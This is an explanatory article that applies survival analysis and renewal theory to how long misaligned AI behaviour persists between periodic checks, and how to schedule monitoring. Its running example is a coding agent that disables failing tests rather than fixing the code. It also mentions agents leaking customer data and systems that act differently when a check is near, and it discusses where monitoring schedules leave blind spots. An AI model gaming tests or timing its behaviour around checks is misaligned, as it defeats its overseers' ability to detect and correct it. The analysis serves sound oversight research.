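# How long misaligned AI behaviour can persist undetected under periodic monitoring

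## The times between onset, detection and correction

An AI system that starts acting against the intentions of its developers or users continues until the behaviour stops by itself or someone finds and corrects it. Developers seldom watch every action as it happens. They read samples of transcripts, commission audits and run automated scans, and they do much of this work at intervals, such as every hour, every week or before each release. A problem can persist unnoticed between checks. How long it persists is a waiting-time problem, and most of the mathematics for it is older than modern AI. Reliability engineers needed it for equipment such as standby pumps, whose faults stay hidden until somebody tests them.

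This section uses an invented case to define its terms. A software company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision, to work on its products. On day 3, the agent starts disabling failing tests instead of fixing the code. The company reviews the agent's work once a week. Reviewers miss the disabled tests on day 7 and find them on day 14. Engineers correct the agent on day 16, but it disables tests again on day 40.

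The agent is in an *unsafe state* from day 3 to day 16, in which a system acts, or is disposed to act, against its developers' or users' intentions. One unbroken stay in such a state is an *episode*. Each weekly review is a *check*, meaning any inspection that could reveal an episode, and the seven days between reviews are the *monitoring interval*, T. The correction on day 16 is a *reset*, an intervention meant to return the system to a safe state. A restart, a rollback, retraining or a patch would also count.

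The *undetected time* runs from onset to detection, here 11 days. If an episode ends before any check finds it, the undetected time runs to its end. The response time, from detection to correction, is 2 days, which makes the total exposure 13 days. The *recurrence time*, from the reset to the next onset, is 24 days. If the review on day 7 had caught the episode, the undetected time would have been 4 days, so the miss added one full monitoring interval.

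On day 14, the company may underestimate how long the behaviour went undetected. If it trusts its clean review from day 7, it will place the onset between the two reviews and conclude that the behaviour went undetected for at most seven days. Only the edit history of the test files would show that it began on day 3.

### Two meanings of "return time"

"Return time" means recovery time in ecology but the interval between extreme events in climate statistics, so a short return time is desirable in the first sense and undesirable in the second. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) traces the idea to ecological work on how fast a disturbed system settles back to equilibrium. A common definition is the time a disturbance takes to shrink to 1/e, about 37%, of its initial size. *Power-Law Persistence in the Atmosphere* (Bunde, Eichner and colleagues, 2003) defines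 return time as the time between two events that reach a given threshold.

Here, *return time* has only its ecological sense, the time an unsafe system takes to come back to a safe state without intervention. The recurrence time runs from the reset to the next onset. In the example it is 24 days, while the time from one onset to the next is 37 days. The coding agent's return time is unknown because engineers stepped in on day 16. We know only that it would have been longer than 13 days.

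### What counts as misaligned behaviour

None of this requires the agent to have a hidden plan. It may disable tests simply because it was rewarded in training for test suites without failures. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how quickly monitors detect trouble, likewise defines a "rogue" agent by actions that depart from the authorised task and cause or risk harm, regardless of intent.

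A series of actions can be unsafe even if each one looks acceptable. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves a working file and sends the summary, which still contains raw customer data, through an external mail service. A reviewer who judged each step alone would probably approve them all. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) concludes that assessors of systems with memory should judge whole trajectories, because a trajectory can be unsafe even when the system looks compliant at every turn.

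The definition of an unsafe state given above is wider than the one in *StepShield* in that it includes dispositions. Suppose a faulty update gave the coding agent its habit on day 1, but the agent did not encounter a failing test until day 3. The onset then moves to day 1 and the undetected time grows to 13 days, although nobody could have found a disabled test before day 3. Anyone who reports a detection delay has to choose between these starting points, and the choice matters most for habits that rarely show in behaviour.

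### One run, one model or a whole deployment

The answer also depends on whether one is timing a single run, the model or the whole deployment. A run of the coding agent might last 40 minutes. If the agent disables a test halfway through, the episode in that run lasts 20 minutes. The underlying model has the same tendency in the next run, so the model's episode lasts the full 13 days. If another team uses the same agent and doesn't install the correction until day 30, the company's whole deployment has been exposed for 27 days. All three figures are correct, but the longest is almost 2,000 times the shortest.

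Clean runs are weak evidence that a model is safe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. If those percentages refer to independent runs, there is about a 90% chance that ten runs in a row look clean, even though the agent is unsafe throughout. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

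Research has concentrated on short time scales. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks on agents by time scale. Some play out within one call to the model and some within one session. Others build up across sessions through the agent's memory, sit in the model's weights or training data, or have no distinct moment of attack. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests anything slower than a session. The survey covers attacks rather than misbehaviour in general, but the slow cases are the ones for which weekly or monthly checks matter.

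### Hours or steps

Felicia and colleagues measure delay in agent steps. Their benchmark contains 9,429 synthetic records of coding agents, generated by language models from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns. Each rogue record has a mark at the step where the agent leaves its task, and the delay is the number of steps from that mark to the monitor's first alert. The average delay covers only the episodes that the monitor flags, so a monitor that catches the easy cases and misses the rest can look fast. The delay should therefore be reported with the detection rate. Because the records are synthetic and average 12.7 steps, they can be used to rank monitors but not to estimate how long real episodes last.

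Converting steps into hours requires knowing how fast the agent acts. Modgil (2026, *Bistable by Construction*) timed a small model in a simple tool-using loop and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, based on 65 intervals in five runs. Modgil calls this a lower bound for loops built on larger models. At that pace, a delay of three steps lasts under five seconds, and an agent that never paused would take roughly 400,000 actions between two weekly checks. If a person approves every action and needs ten minutes each time, the same three steps take half an hour.

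A monitor can work or fail depending on whether it measures time in seconds or actions. Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging sessions through a monitor whose alarm score rose with signs of trouble and faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. With actions one second apart, the alarm triggered in all 20 sessions and stayed on. With the same actions 150 seconds or more apart, it never triggered. A simpler monitor that updated its score after each action, regardless of the time elapsed, gave identical alarms at every pace.

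### Survival functions, hazard rates and tails

Waiting times vary from one episode to the next. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with time until death or failure, can describe this variation. The *survival function* S(t) is the chance that the wait lasts longer than t. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the wait ends at time t, given that it has not ended yet. It equals −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which S falls divided by its current value.

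Distributions of undetected time can have the same mean but differ greatly in how likely long times are. For example, an exponential distribution with survival function e^(−t/10) and a power-law-type distribution with survival function (1 + t/10)^(−2), with t in days, both have a mean of 10 days.

| | Exponential | Power-law type |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 days | 10 days |
| Median | 6.9 days | 4.1 days |
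| Chance of exceeding 10 days | 37% | 25% |
| Chance of exceeding 30 days | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Chance of exceeding 100 days | 0.005% | 0.8% |
| Hazard rate at onset | 0.10 per day | 0.20 per day |
| Hazard rate after 90 days | 0.10 per day | 0.02 per day |
| Expected further wait after 30 days | 10 days | 40 days |

For about the first 25 days, the power law looks better than the exponential because more episodes end early under it. A company with a dozen short episodes on record would probably prefer it. Beyond about 25 days the exponential looks better, and an episode of more than 100 days is about 180 times as likely under the power law.

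Under the exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant, so an episode that has gone unnoticed for 30 days is as likely to be noticed in the next day as one that began this morning. This property is called *memorylessness*, and the exponential is the only continuous distribution that has it. Under the power law, the hazard rate falls as the episode ages, so the longer a problem has gone unnoticed, the longer it will probably remain unnoticed.

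Memorylessness makes calculations easy, and models of AI agents often assume it. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat an agent's path towards a violation as a Markov chain, in which the next move depends only on the present risk level. In their fitted model, an agent at the "mild" level has a 13% chance of jumping straight to a violation at each step, however long it has been at that level. The assumption failed when they tested it on their sandbox runs, where using the last three risk levels instead of one raised the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%. They kept the simple chain anyway, because a version with a two-step memory detected no more violations. That choice is reasonable for a monitor that looks five steps ahead, but it would be riskier for estimating how long the longest episodes last, since small errors in the hazard rate accumulate over a long wait.

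A distribution has a *heavy tail* if its chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are the main example. Santhanam and Kantz (2008), in *Return interval distribution of extreme events and long term memory*, studied the gaps between extreme values in a series of measurements. When the measurements are uncorrelated, the gaps follow an exponential distribution. When correlations die away slowly, long gaps follow a "stretched" exponential, which has a heavy tail, but a thinner one than a power law. According to *Short term prediction of extreme returns based on the recurrence interval analysis* (2016), a study of financial markets, some processes with long nonlinear memory do produce power-law gaps. These results come from mathematics, simulation and market data and may not apply to AI systems, but they are a reason to test for an exponential distribution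 before assuming one.

With some power laws even the mean disappears. If S(t) falls like t^(−α) for large t, the mean is finite only when α is greater than 1. The power law in the table has α = 2 and so has a mean, though its variance is infinite and averages over a few dozen episodes will jump about. Change the exponent to 1, so that S(t) = 1/(1 + t/10), and half of all episodes still end within 10 days, but the mean is infinite. In practice the average then depends on how long one is prepared to watch. If one stops the clock on every episode at 100 days the average is 24 days; at 1,000 days it is 46, and at 10,000 days it is 69. (Many papers quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one, so the same condition reads "greater than 2" there.)

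### The simplest model

The simplest model of undetected time rests on four assumptions:

1. Checks are perfect. The *detection probability* p, the chance that one check reveals an episode that is under way, equals 1. The coding agent broke this assumption on day 7.
2. Checks come at fixed intervals, so T is always the same. A review that somebody postpones over a holiday breaks it.
3. Onset has nothing to do with the schedule, so an episode is as likely to begin just after a check as just before one. This fails if the company ships each new version the morning after a review, or if the system behaves differently when a check is near.
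4. Every reset gives a fresh start. After it the process begins again, independent of everything that happened before, which is known as the *renewal assumption*. A second onset on day 40 does not contradict it. What it rules out is that the first episode made the second one likelier or sooner. Weather-like records with long memory fail here: Bunde and colleagues found in simulated series of that kind that short gaps between extremes tend to follow short gaps, and long gaps follow long ones.

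## Perfect checks at regular and irregular intervals

The four assumptions of the simplest model determine how long an episode goes undetected. Suppose that onsets arrive at a constant average rate λ and that a perfect check takes place every T. If onsets are rare compared with checks (λT is much smaller than 1), an onset is about equally likely at any moment between two checks. The undetected time is therefore roughly uniform between 0, for an onset just before a check, and T, for one just after, with a mean of T/2. With λ episodes per unit of time, each lasting T/2 on average, the system is unsafe for about λT/2 of the time. For one onset a year and weekly checks, that is 1/52 × 1/2, or about 1% of the time, which is three and a half days a year.

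This result follows from general probability and would hold for any hidden fault. The approximation gets worse as checks become rarer, because a system that is already unsafe cannot begin a second episode. The exact unsafe fraction is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). For weekly checks the difference is negligible, but with one check a year the approximation gives 50% and the exact formula gives 37%.

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation for backup pumps and diesel generators, which can fail unnoticed during long idle periods. Golay's MIT lecture slides, *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)* (2005), give the example of a component that fails on average once in 10,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours. It is out of order for λT/2, or 5%, of the standby time. *A stochastic alternating renewal process model for unavailability analysis* (van der Weide and Pandey, 2015) gives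 an example in which failures come every 17.72 months on average, inspections take place every 4 months, and a repair takes about a week. The unavailability is 12.7%, while the approximation λT/2 gives 11.3% for undetected failures alone. Tang (2024) summarises this example in *Availability Analysis of Standby Safety Installations in Nuclear Facilities via Renewal Theory*.

The comparison with AI systems is imperfect, because a failed pump does harm only if it is needed in an accident, whereas a coding agent that disables tests does damage every day. The pump is more like an automated scan that has stopped running without anyone knowing.

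### Why perfect checks cut off the tail

If checks are perfect and spaced T apart, no episode can stay undetected for longer than T. The survival function of the undetected time t is 1 − t/T up to T and zero after that. Its hazard rate, 1/(T − t), rises as t approaches T, so an episode that has already gone undetected for a long time will soon be caught. Under a power law, the hazard rate would fall with t, and an older episode would be likely to stay undetected for longer.

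The cap holds however long the episodes would last if nobody intervened. In the extreme case from the previous section, episodes end by themselves with survival function 1/(1 + t/10), where t is in days, and their mean duration is infinite. With a perfect weekly check, some episodes end by themselves before the next check, the check catches the rest, and the mean undetected time is 2.9 days.

So if a company believes it runs perfect weekly checks but its undetected times have a heavy tail, it is wrong about its checks. Either some gaps between checks are much longer than a week, or the checks miss things, as a later section discusses. The cap on undetected time also applies only to what the checks cover. It would not have applied to the contractor traffic in Anthropic's monitoring gap, a recorded case discussed later.

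### Irregular gaps and the inspection paradox

Reviewers go on holiday, scans crash, and a team that is busy with a release puts off its audit. Suppose the gaps between checks have lengths T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. An onset at a random moment falls in gap i with probability Tᵢ/ΣT, because a long gap takes up more of the calendar than a short one. Once there, it waits Tᵢ/2 on average. Multiplying the two and adding up over all gaps gives a mean wait of ΣTᵢ²/(2ΣTᵢ), or

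E[T²] / (2E[T]).

If all gaps are equal, this reduces to T/2. If they vary, it equals (E[T]/2)(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, so it is always larger than half the average gap.

Suppose there are 100 gaps between checks, of which 99 last one week and one lasts 48 weeks. The average gap is 1.47 weeks. The squares of the gaps sum to 99 + 2,304 = 2,403 and the gaps sum to 147, so the mean wait is 2,403/(2 × 147), or about 8.2 weeks. Weekly checks throughout would have given a mean wait of half a week, and the same 100 checks spaced evenly over the 147 weeks would have given one of about 0.74 weeks.

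Almost all of this average delay comes from the one long gap. Misaligned behaviour has about a 33% chance of starting in that gap, and if it does, it goes undetected for 24 weeks on average. The median time to detection is still only about five days, so a company judging by its typical episode could conclude that its monitoring works well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends designing continuous monitoring to minimise the mean time to detection. Monitoring continuously during the other 99 weeks would cut that mean only from 8.2 to 7.8 weeks, while adding weekly checks in the long gap would cut it to 0.5 weeks.

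The gap that contains a randomly timed event tends to be longer than a typical gap, unless all gaps are equal. This is known as the *inspection paradox*. In the example, the gap containing the event averages 16.3 weeks, compared with 1.47 weeks for a typical gap. Rauwolf and Kamps (2024) state in *On Non-Occurrence of the Inspection Paradox* that if gaps are independent and come from one distribution, the gap in progress at a given time is at least as likely to exceed any given length as an ordinary gap is.

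The Japanese physicist Torahiko Terada described the effect in an essay on Tokyo trams, which Masuda and Hiraoka translated and analysed in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (2020). One evening in June he timed the southbound trams near Jimbocho station. The 19 complete gaps in his record average 100 seconds, for which the formula gives a mean wait of 75 seconds, rather than the 50 a passenger might expect. He had also seen no southbound tram for at least 11 minutes before the first one arrived. Counting that stretch as an 11-minute gap raises the mean gap to 128 seconds and the mean wait to about 140, so the mean wait exceeds the mean gap. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) describes this as the real surprise. According to *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010), the ratio of mean wait to mean gap can take any value from 1/2 to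 infinity.

### When the gaps themselves have a heavy tail

A wait longer than t requires an onset in a gap longer than t, with more than t of that gap still to run. For gaps with survival function G, the chance of such a wait is the integral of G from t to infinity, divided by the mean gap. If G falls like t^(−α), the integral falls like t^(−(α−1)). Power-law gaps with tail exponent α therefore produce waits with exponent α − 1, which is a heavier tail. (Masuda and Hiraoka derive the same result in terms of the density exponent.)

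For α between 1 and 2, the mean wait is infinite even though the mean gap is finite. The table compares four schedules, each with an average gap of one week. The gaps in the two power-law schedules have survival functions (1 + t/2)^(−3) and (1 + t)^(−2), with t in weeks.

| Schedule | Gaps over 3 weeks | Mean wait | Waits over 3 weeks | Waits over 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly weekly | none | 0.5 weeks | none | none |
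| Random (exponential gaps) | 5.0% | 1 week | 5.0% | 0.005% |
| Power-law gaps, α = 3 | 6.4% | 2 weeks | 16% | 2.8% |
| Power-law gaps, α = 2 | 6.3% | infinite | 25% | 9.1% |

The last three schedules have about the same share of gaps longer than three weeks, so a company that only counted its overdue reviews could hardly tell them apart. Yet a wait of more than ten weeks is about 2,000 times as likely under the last schedule as under the random one. The random schedule doubles the mean wait compared with fixed weekly checks and sets no upper limit on it. These drawbacks may be acceptable because unpredictable checks help defend against systems that behave differently when a check is near (discussed in a later section).

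*Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) reports that the gaps between events in many empirical records have heavy tails spanning several orders of magnitude, and gives a power law with an exponential cutoff as one way to describe them. With a cutoff, the mean wait for the next check is finite, but it can depend heavily on where the cutoff lies. Reviews that happen whenever somebody finds the time would plausibly follow this pattern, while scans on a timer would not unless the timer broke. A simple remedy is an alarm that triggers when a check is overdue, because limiting the longest gap restores the cap on how long misaligned behaviour can go undetected.

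### How often to check

Guidance for AI developers mostly describes when monitoring should be more frequent, without specifying an interval. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends more frequent monitoring for systems in higher risk classes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more frequent assessment of things that change faster, with continuous automated monitoring for those that change fastest, such as the behaviour of a public interface.

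To get a number, one has to put a price on checks and on unsafe time. Let c be the cost of one check and d the cost per unit of time that the system is unsafe. Checks cost c/T per unit of time. The system is unsafe for λT/2 of the time, which costs λdT/2. The total, c/T + λdT/2, is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + λd/2, equals zero, which gives

T* = √(2c/(λd)).

Suppose an audit costs $2,000, an unsafe day costs $5,000, and the system becomes unsafe once a year. Then T* is about 17 days. The audits and the unsafe time each cost $117 a day, for a total of $234. These two costs are always equal at the optimum. Weekly audits would raise the total to $334 a day. If an automated scan could replace the audit for $20, the best interval would be 1.7 days. Because T* is proportional to the square root of the audit's cost, a check that is 100 times cheaper should be only ten times as frequent.

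Nobody knows λ or d with any precision for a new AI system, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in these estimates. If the onset rate is four times as high as the company thought, its interval is twice as long as it should be and the total cost is 25% above the minimum. The assumption that damage grows in proportion to time is a larger worry. If one long episode does more harm than many short ones with the same total length, T* is too long.

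Checks can take up operating time as well as money. Testing a standby pump usually means taking it out of service, and Golay chooses the interval that keeps the component available for as much of the time as possible. Each test in his example takes 25 hours, and 1% of tests lead to a 60-hour repair, so the average downtime per test is 25.6 hours. The formula gives an interval of √(2 × 25.6 / 0.0001), or about 716 hours, close to a month. Tests can also cause faults through wear or incorrect reassembly, and Golay allows for defects that a test leaves behind or fails to examine. If these defects make the component unavailable at the start of 2% of cycles, overall unavailability with 1,000-hour intervals rises from about 7% to 8.7%. Reading an AI agent's transcripts does not wear the agent out, so those checks mainly use reviewers' time and computing.

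Golay's slides give the example of a plant that has two backup generators and needs only one. If they are tested half an interval apart instead of one right after the other, the average chance that both are down is three eighths lower, and the peak is half as high. Staggering also helps when reviewing AI systems. If two teams each run a perfect weekly review on the same afternoon, the mean wait for detection is three and a half days. If they work half a week apart, it falls to 1.75 days with the same number of reviews.

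### Systems that drift

In the model so far, a system jumps suddenly from safe to unsafe. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) model an agent whose quality drifts by small random amounts. An evaluation measures that quality approximately, and the variance of the firm's estimate then grows by q each week. If each unit of variance costs the firm κ per week in bad decisions, evaluating every h weeks costs an average of c/h + κqh/2 per week, plus a remainder due to measurement error. When measurement error is small compared with the drift between evaluations, the best interval is √(2c/(κq)).

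This is the earlier formula with κq in place of λd. The two agree because in both models the expected loss grows linearly between checks, though the loss comes from a running fault in the jump model and from acting on outdated information in the drift model. Zhang and Esposito trace the reasoning to Duncan's 1956 work on how often a factory should sample its output. They add that continuous evaluation is right only in the limit of very fast drift or very cheap checks.

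Zhang and Esposito's data come from an agent that conducts live job interviews by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 roughly fortnightly batches, mostly for technical faults such as long pauses or sound out of step with the picture, so the study concerns reliability rather than misalignment. Zhang and Esposito did not observe the cost of a batch or the loss from unreliability, so they did not compute an optimal interval. Instead, they estimated that an evaluation goes stale after about five weeks (95% interval 1 to 21 weeks), when the uncertainty is as large as the biggest change they had seen around a new release.

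The drift model described the agent's overall score rather badly. The score moved in a few steps, which is closer to the jump model, and no measurable drift remained once the analysis allowed for steps at the three releases and another in late May. The rate of critical failures moved more gradually. The late-May step was an improvement, but the firm's change log contained no release to explain it. If a harmful step had come at the same time, a firm that checked only after releases would not have found it until the middle of July.

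The study also shows that a short interval may achieve little by itself. For half of a batch, the reviewers signed off their scores about seven days after the interviews, a delay as long as the mean wait of T/2 under fortnightly checks. Findings arrived every two weeks, but the production system changed only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though they note that bundling fixes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. In either case, more frequent checks would have shortened the undetected time, but not necessarily the total exposure.

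### Checking within a task

Equal spacing is best only if an onset is equally likely at any time, which is often not the case within a single task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for choosing the steps after which an agent should stop and ask its user to confirm its work. Each step has its own chance of success, and a mistake spoils everything after it until the user finds it. Checking late leaves more steps to search through and redo, but checking early interrupts the user. The model works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, the best plan is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the gap between checks is wider where the agent is more reliable.

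Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Everyone tried both the model's checkpoints and a single confirmation at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

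The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. Every paired trial contained a mistake, but at the model's success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks in those runs would only take time. The experiment also had no condition with evenly spaced checks, so it supports checking before the end but cannot show how much the careful placement of checks added.

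In its measurements, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checkpoints, because users had fewer recent steps to consider. The cost of a check thus depends on how much has happened since the previous one, as it does for a reviewer who must read every transcript since last week. If a check costs a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the interval T, the proportional part adds up to the same weekly total whatever the interval. Only the fixed part belongs in the formula for T*, so a company that uses its whole audit bill divided by the number of audits as the cost of a check will check too seldom.

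### Schedules that adapt

A schedule can also depend on what earlier checks found. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for coding agents that first inspects the agent's work after 5 steps. If the agent is on track or has made only minor slips, the monitor gives advice and lengthens the interval by 2 steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is in serious trouble, the monitor discards the agent's proposed step, makes it try again and returns to an interval of 5 steps.

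An adaptive schedule that lengthens the gap after each clean check can catch misalignment sooner than equal gaps only if some runs are persistently less risky than others, so that a clean check is evidence of a safer run. If onsets are memoryless and every run is equally risky, a clean check reveals nothing about future risk, and lengthening the gaps only increases the mean wait from onset to the next check. At Cadence's settings, six clean checks come after gaps of 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 steps. For onsets at a constant rate, the mean wait over those 60 steps is 5.6 steps, compared with 5.0 for six equal gaps.

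Coding tasks seem to differ in this way. Wang and colleagues split 300 programming problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark into 145 that an agent had solved without help and 155 that it had failed. They then ran the agent again with a monitor checking it at fixed intervals. On the problems it had solved before, the success rate stayed above 88% at every interval tested. On the others, it fell from 23.9% with a check every 3 steps to 14.2% with a check every 15.

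In the main experiment, which used a different model, an agent solved 17.0% of the 300 problems without a monitor, 34.0% with a conventional monitor every 5 steps and 42.3% with Cadence. Most of Cadence's advantage over the conventional monitor came from the kind of intervention rather than the schedule. When Wang and colleagues kept Cadence's interventions but fixed the interval at 5 steps, the agent solved 42.0%. The adaptive schedule achieved practically the same result with 5.9 inspections per problem instead of 8.0, and with about 15% less text for the models to process. With a fixed interval of 3 steps, the agent solved 45.7%, but this took more computation and the difference from Cadence was not statistically significant.

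These figures measure solved problems, not undetected time, so they can hide a weakness of adaptive monitors. Checks are furthest apart after a long clean stretch, so a run that turns bad then can go undetected for longer. Cadence limits this time by allowing at most 20 steps between checks. Only 1.7% of inspections in the experiments reached that maximum, so the limit rarely forced an earlier check.

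## Whether an unsafe state ends without intervention

An episode can also end unnoticed between checks. The coding agent might stop disabling tests because the project no longer produces failing ones, or because a later instruction outweighs whatever triggered the behaviour. If most episodes end within minutes, a weekly check will rarely coincide with one, but if none end without intervention, each lasts until a check finds it. How long the system takes to return to a safe state depends mainly on whether anything pulls it back, and probability theory gives exact answers for some simple cases.

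### Drifting at random

Suppose the coding agent keeps notes from session to session. Each session's notes move its habits one step towards disabling tests or one step away, with equal probability. The agent's position then follows a *symmetric random walk*, where positive numbers are unsafe and zero is the boundary. An episode begins when the walk steps from 0 to 1 and ends when it returns to 0.

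The chance that the walk has not returned within 2n steps is C(2n,n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n,n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of 2n. For example, six of the 16 possible four-step walks (37.5%) do not return to zero. *An elementary derivation of first and last return times* (Kostinski and Amir, 2015) obtains the formula by counting paths and shows that it approaches 1/√(πn). Half of all episodes end after two steps, but 8% last more than 100 steps, 2.5% more than 1,000 and 0.8% more than 10,000.

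The walk is certain to return eventually, but its mean return time is infinite because the probability that it has not returned by time t falls only like t^(−1/2). The shortest return is still the most likely, as *Residence Time Near an Absorbing Set* (2018) points out, so a log of such episodes would consist mostly of very short ones.

Even a long record provides little information about such an agent. Over a long walk, the chance of spending at most a fraction x of the time on a given side is (2/π)arcsin√x (Lorek, Łoś and colleagues, 2019, *On testing pseudorandom generators via statistical tests based on the arcsine law*). For x = 0.1 this is 20.5%. Since this can happen on either side, the walk has a 41% chance of spending at least 90% of its time on one side. The chance of a split between 40/60 and 60/40 is only 13%.

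An agent with no tendency in either direction therefore has about a one in five chance of looking safe for at least 90% of a long record, and its next crossing may be far off. Kostinski and Amir quote the probabilist William Feller as saying that in a fair coin-tossing game of any length, there is a 50% chance that the lead never changes in the second half. In *Generalized arcsine laws for a sluggish random walker with subdiffusive growth*, Del Vecchio Del Vecchio and Majumdar (2024) call such paths "stiff" and show that the arcsine formula fails for a walker that slows down as it moves away from the origin. The 41% is therefore specific to the simple walk.

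The mean episode length becomes finite if something ends every episode within T steps. It is then the sum of the probabilities of lasting beyond 0, 1, 2, … and T − 1 steps, which is about √(8T/π), or 1.6√T. That is about 16 steps for T = 100 and 160 for T = 10,000.

A perfect check every T steps does better still, because most onsets happen partway through an interval. The mean undetected time is then about 1.06√T, or 106 steps for T = 10,000, so checking a quarter as often only doubles it. At T = 10,000, 1.6% of episodes would last until a check, but they would account for half of all the undetected time.

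### A pull towards safety

Now suppose each step in unsafe territory has a 60% chance of leading towards safety and a 40% chance of leading away from it. On average, each step brings the agent 0.2 closer to safety, so getting from 1 to 0 takes five steps. The mean episode therefore lasts six steps, counting the one that began it. About 0.2% of episodes exceed 100 steps, and about one in a trillion exceeds 1,000. The share of episodes still going shrinks exponentially, by at least 2% with every further step.

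More generally, if the distance to safety shrinks by at least δ per step on average, the expected return time from distance x is at most about x/δ. Under the 60/40 bias, an agent that a bad update moves 100 steps from safety would need about 500 steps on average to return. The probability that the unsafe episode lasts longer than t steps still falls exponentially for large t.

A weak bias towards safety is hard to distinguish from no bias. If each step has a 51% chance of moving towards safety and a 49% chance of moving away, the mean unsafe episode lasts 51 steps, but the tail of the distribution of episode lengths declines exponentially only on a scale of about 5,000 steps. Until then, it looks much like the tail for a symmetric walk, which has an infinite mean. A company with records of a few hundred steps could not tell from the tail whether the true mean was 51 steps or infinite.

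If the random walk is biased away from safety, it may never return to a safe state. *First passage statistics of active random walks* (2022) notes that a biased walk on an unbounded line is not certain to return to its starting point. If each step has a 60% chance of moving away from safety and a 40% chance of moving toward it, a third of unsafe episodes never end.

### States that are hard or impossible to leave

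An *absorbing* state is one that the system cannot leave. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without restarts, defines it as a state from which no permitted actions lead back to the starting conditions. If every step carries at least a fixed risk of entering such a state, the agent will eventually enter one. At a risk of 0.1% per step, 37% of agents have not entered one after 1,000 steps, and 0.7% have not after 5,000.

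If the risk of entering the unsafe state falls quickly enough over time, some agents will never enter it. For example, if the risk is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of all agents will stay safe forever. An agent that becomes more reliable with experience could in principle behave like this.

A system can leave a *metastable* state only through an unlikely run of chance events that carries it over a barrier. The expected time to escape grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the variance of the noise, a relation that physicists associate with Hendrik Kramers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies this relation to a model of how courts treat liability clauses for AI services. The expected recovery time is 10³⁵ periods at a noise level of 0.05 and 10⁴ periods at 0.15. The model concerns legal doctrine rather than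 the behaviour of AI systems, but it illustrates how much the estimated recovery time can depend on the assumed noise level.

Failed escapes from a metastable state soon stop affecting the system's later behaviour, so its return time is roughly exponentially distributed, with a very long mean. The table compares a metastable state whose mean return time is 10,000 steps with the other cases. The last row assumes a perfect check every 10,000 steps.

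| | Symmetric walk | 60/40 pull to safety | Metastable | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median return time | 2 steps | 2 steps | 6,900 steps | no return |
| Mean return time | infinite | 6 steps | 10,000 steps | no return |
| Longer than 100 steps | 8% | 0.2% | 99% | 100% |
| Longer than 10,000 steps | 0.8% | almost none | 37% | 100% |
| Longer than 100,000 steps | 0.25% | almost none | 0.005% | 100% |
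| Mean undetected time with checks | 106 steps | 6 steps | 3,700 steps | 5,000 steps |

The heavy-tailed walk has the longest average unsafe episode of the three systems that return when there are no checks. Under regular checks, the metastable system stays unsafe about 35 times as long per episode as the walk, although its tail is thin. For a company that checks regularly, whether a typical episode outlasts the monitoring interval therefore matters more than whether the tail is heavy. The heavy tail matters most where checks are absent or fail.

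### Models that assume the answer

Several models of AI systems assume from the outset whether an unsafe state can end. *SafetyDrift*, by Dhodapkar and Pishori, uses a Markov chain in which a violation is an absorbing state, one the chain never leaves, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. The chain tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read and the most powerful kind of tool it has used, neither of which can fall, as well as whether the agent's actions can be undone.

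Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. Violations occurred in 3% of code debugging runs, 4% of system administration runs, 80% of data handling runs and 100% of research and communication runs. They define a "point of no return" as a risk level from which the estimated chance of a violation within five steps is at least 85%. In communication tasks, that chance is 85.1% from the "mild" level and 96.9% from the "elevated" level, so both meet the definition. In debugging and administration tasks, it stays below 5% from every level.

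These differences make pooled figures unreliable. The transition probabilities for all tasks imply that an agent at the safe level takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, but that average fits neither the communication tasks nor the debugging tasks. The rates for communication tasks may also be too high, because the labels show whether an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it removed that data before sending the email.

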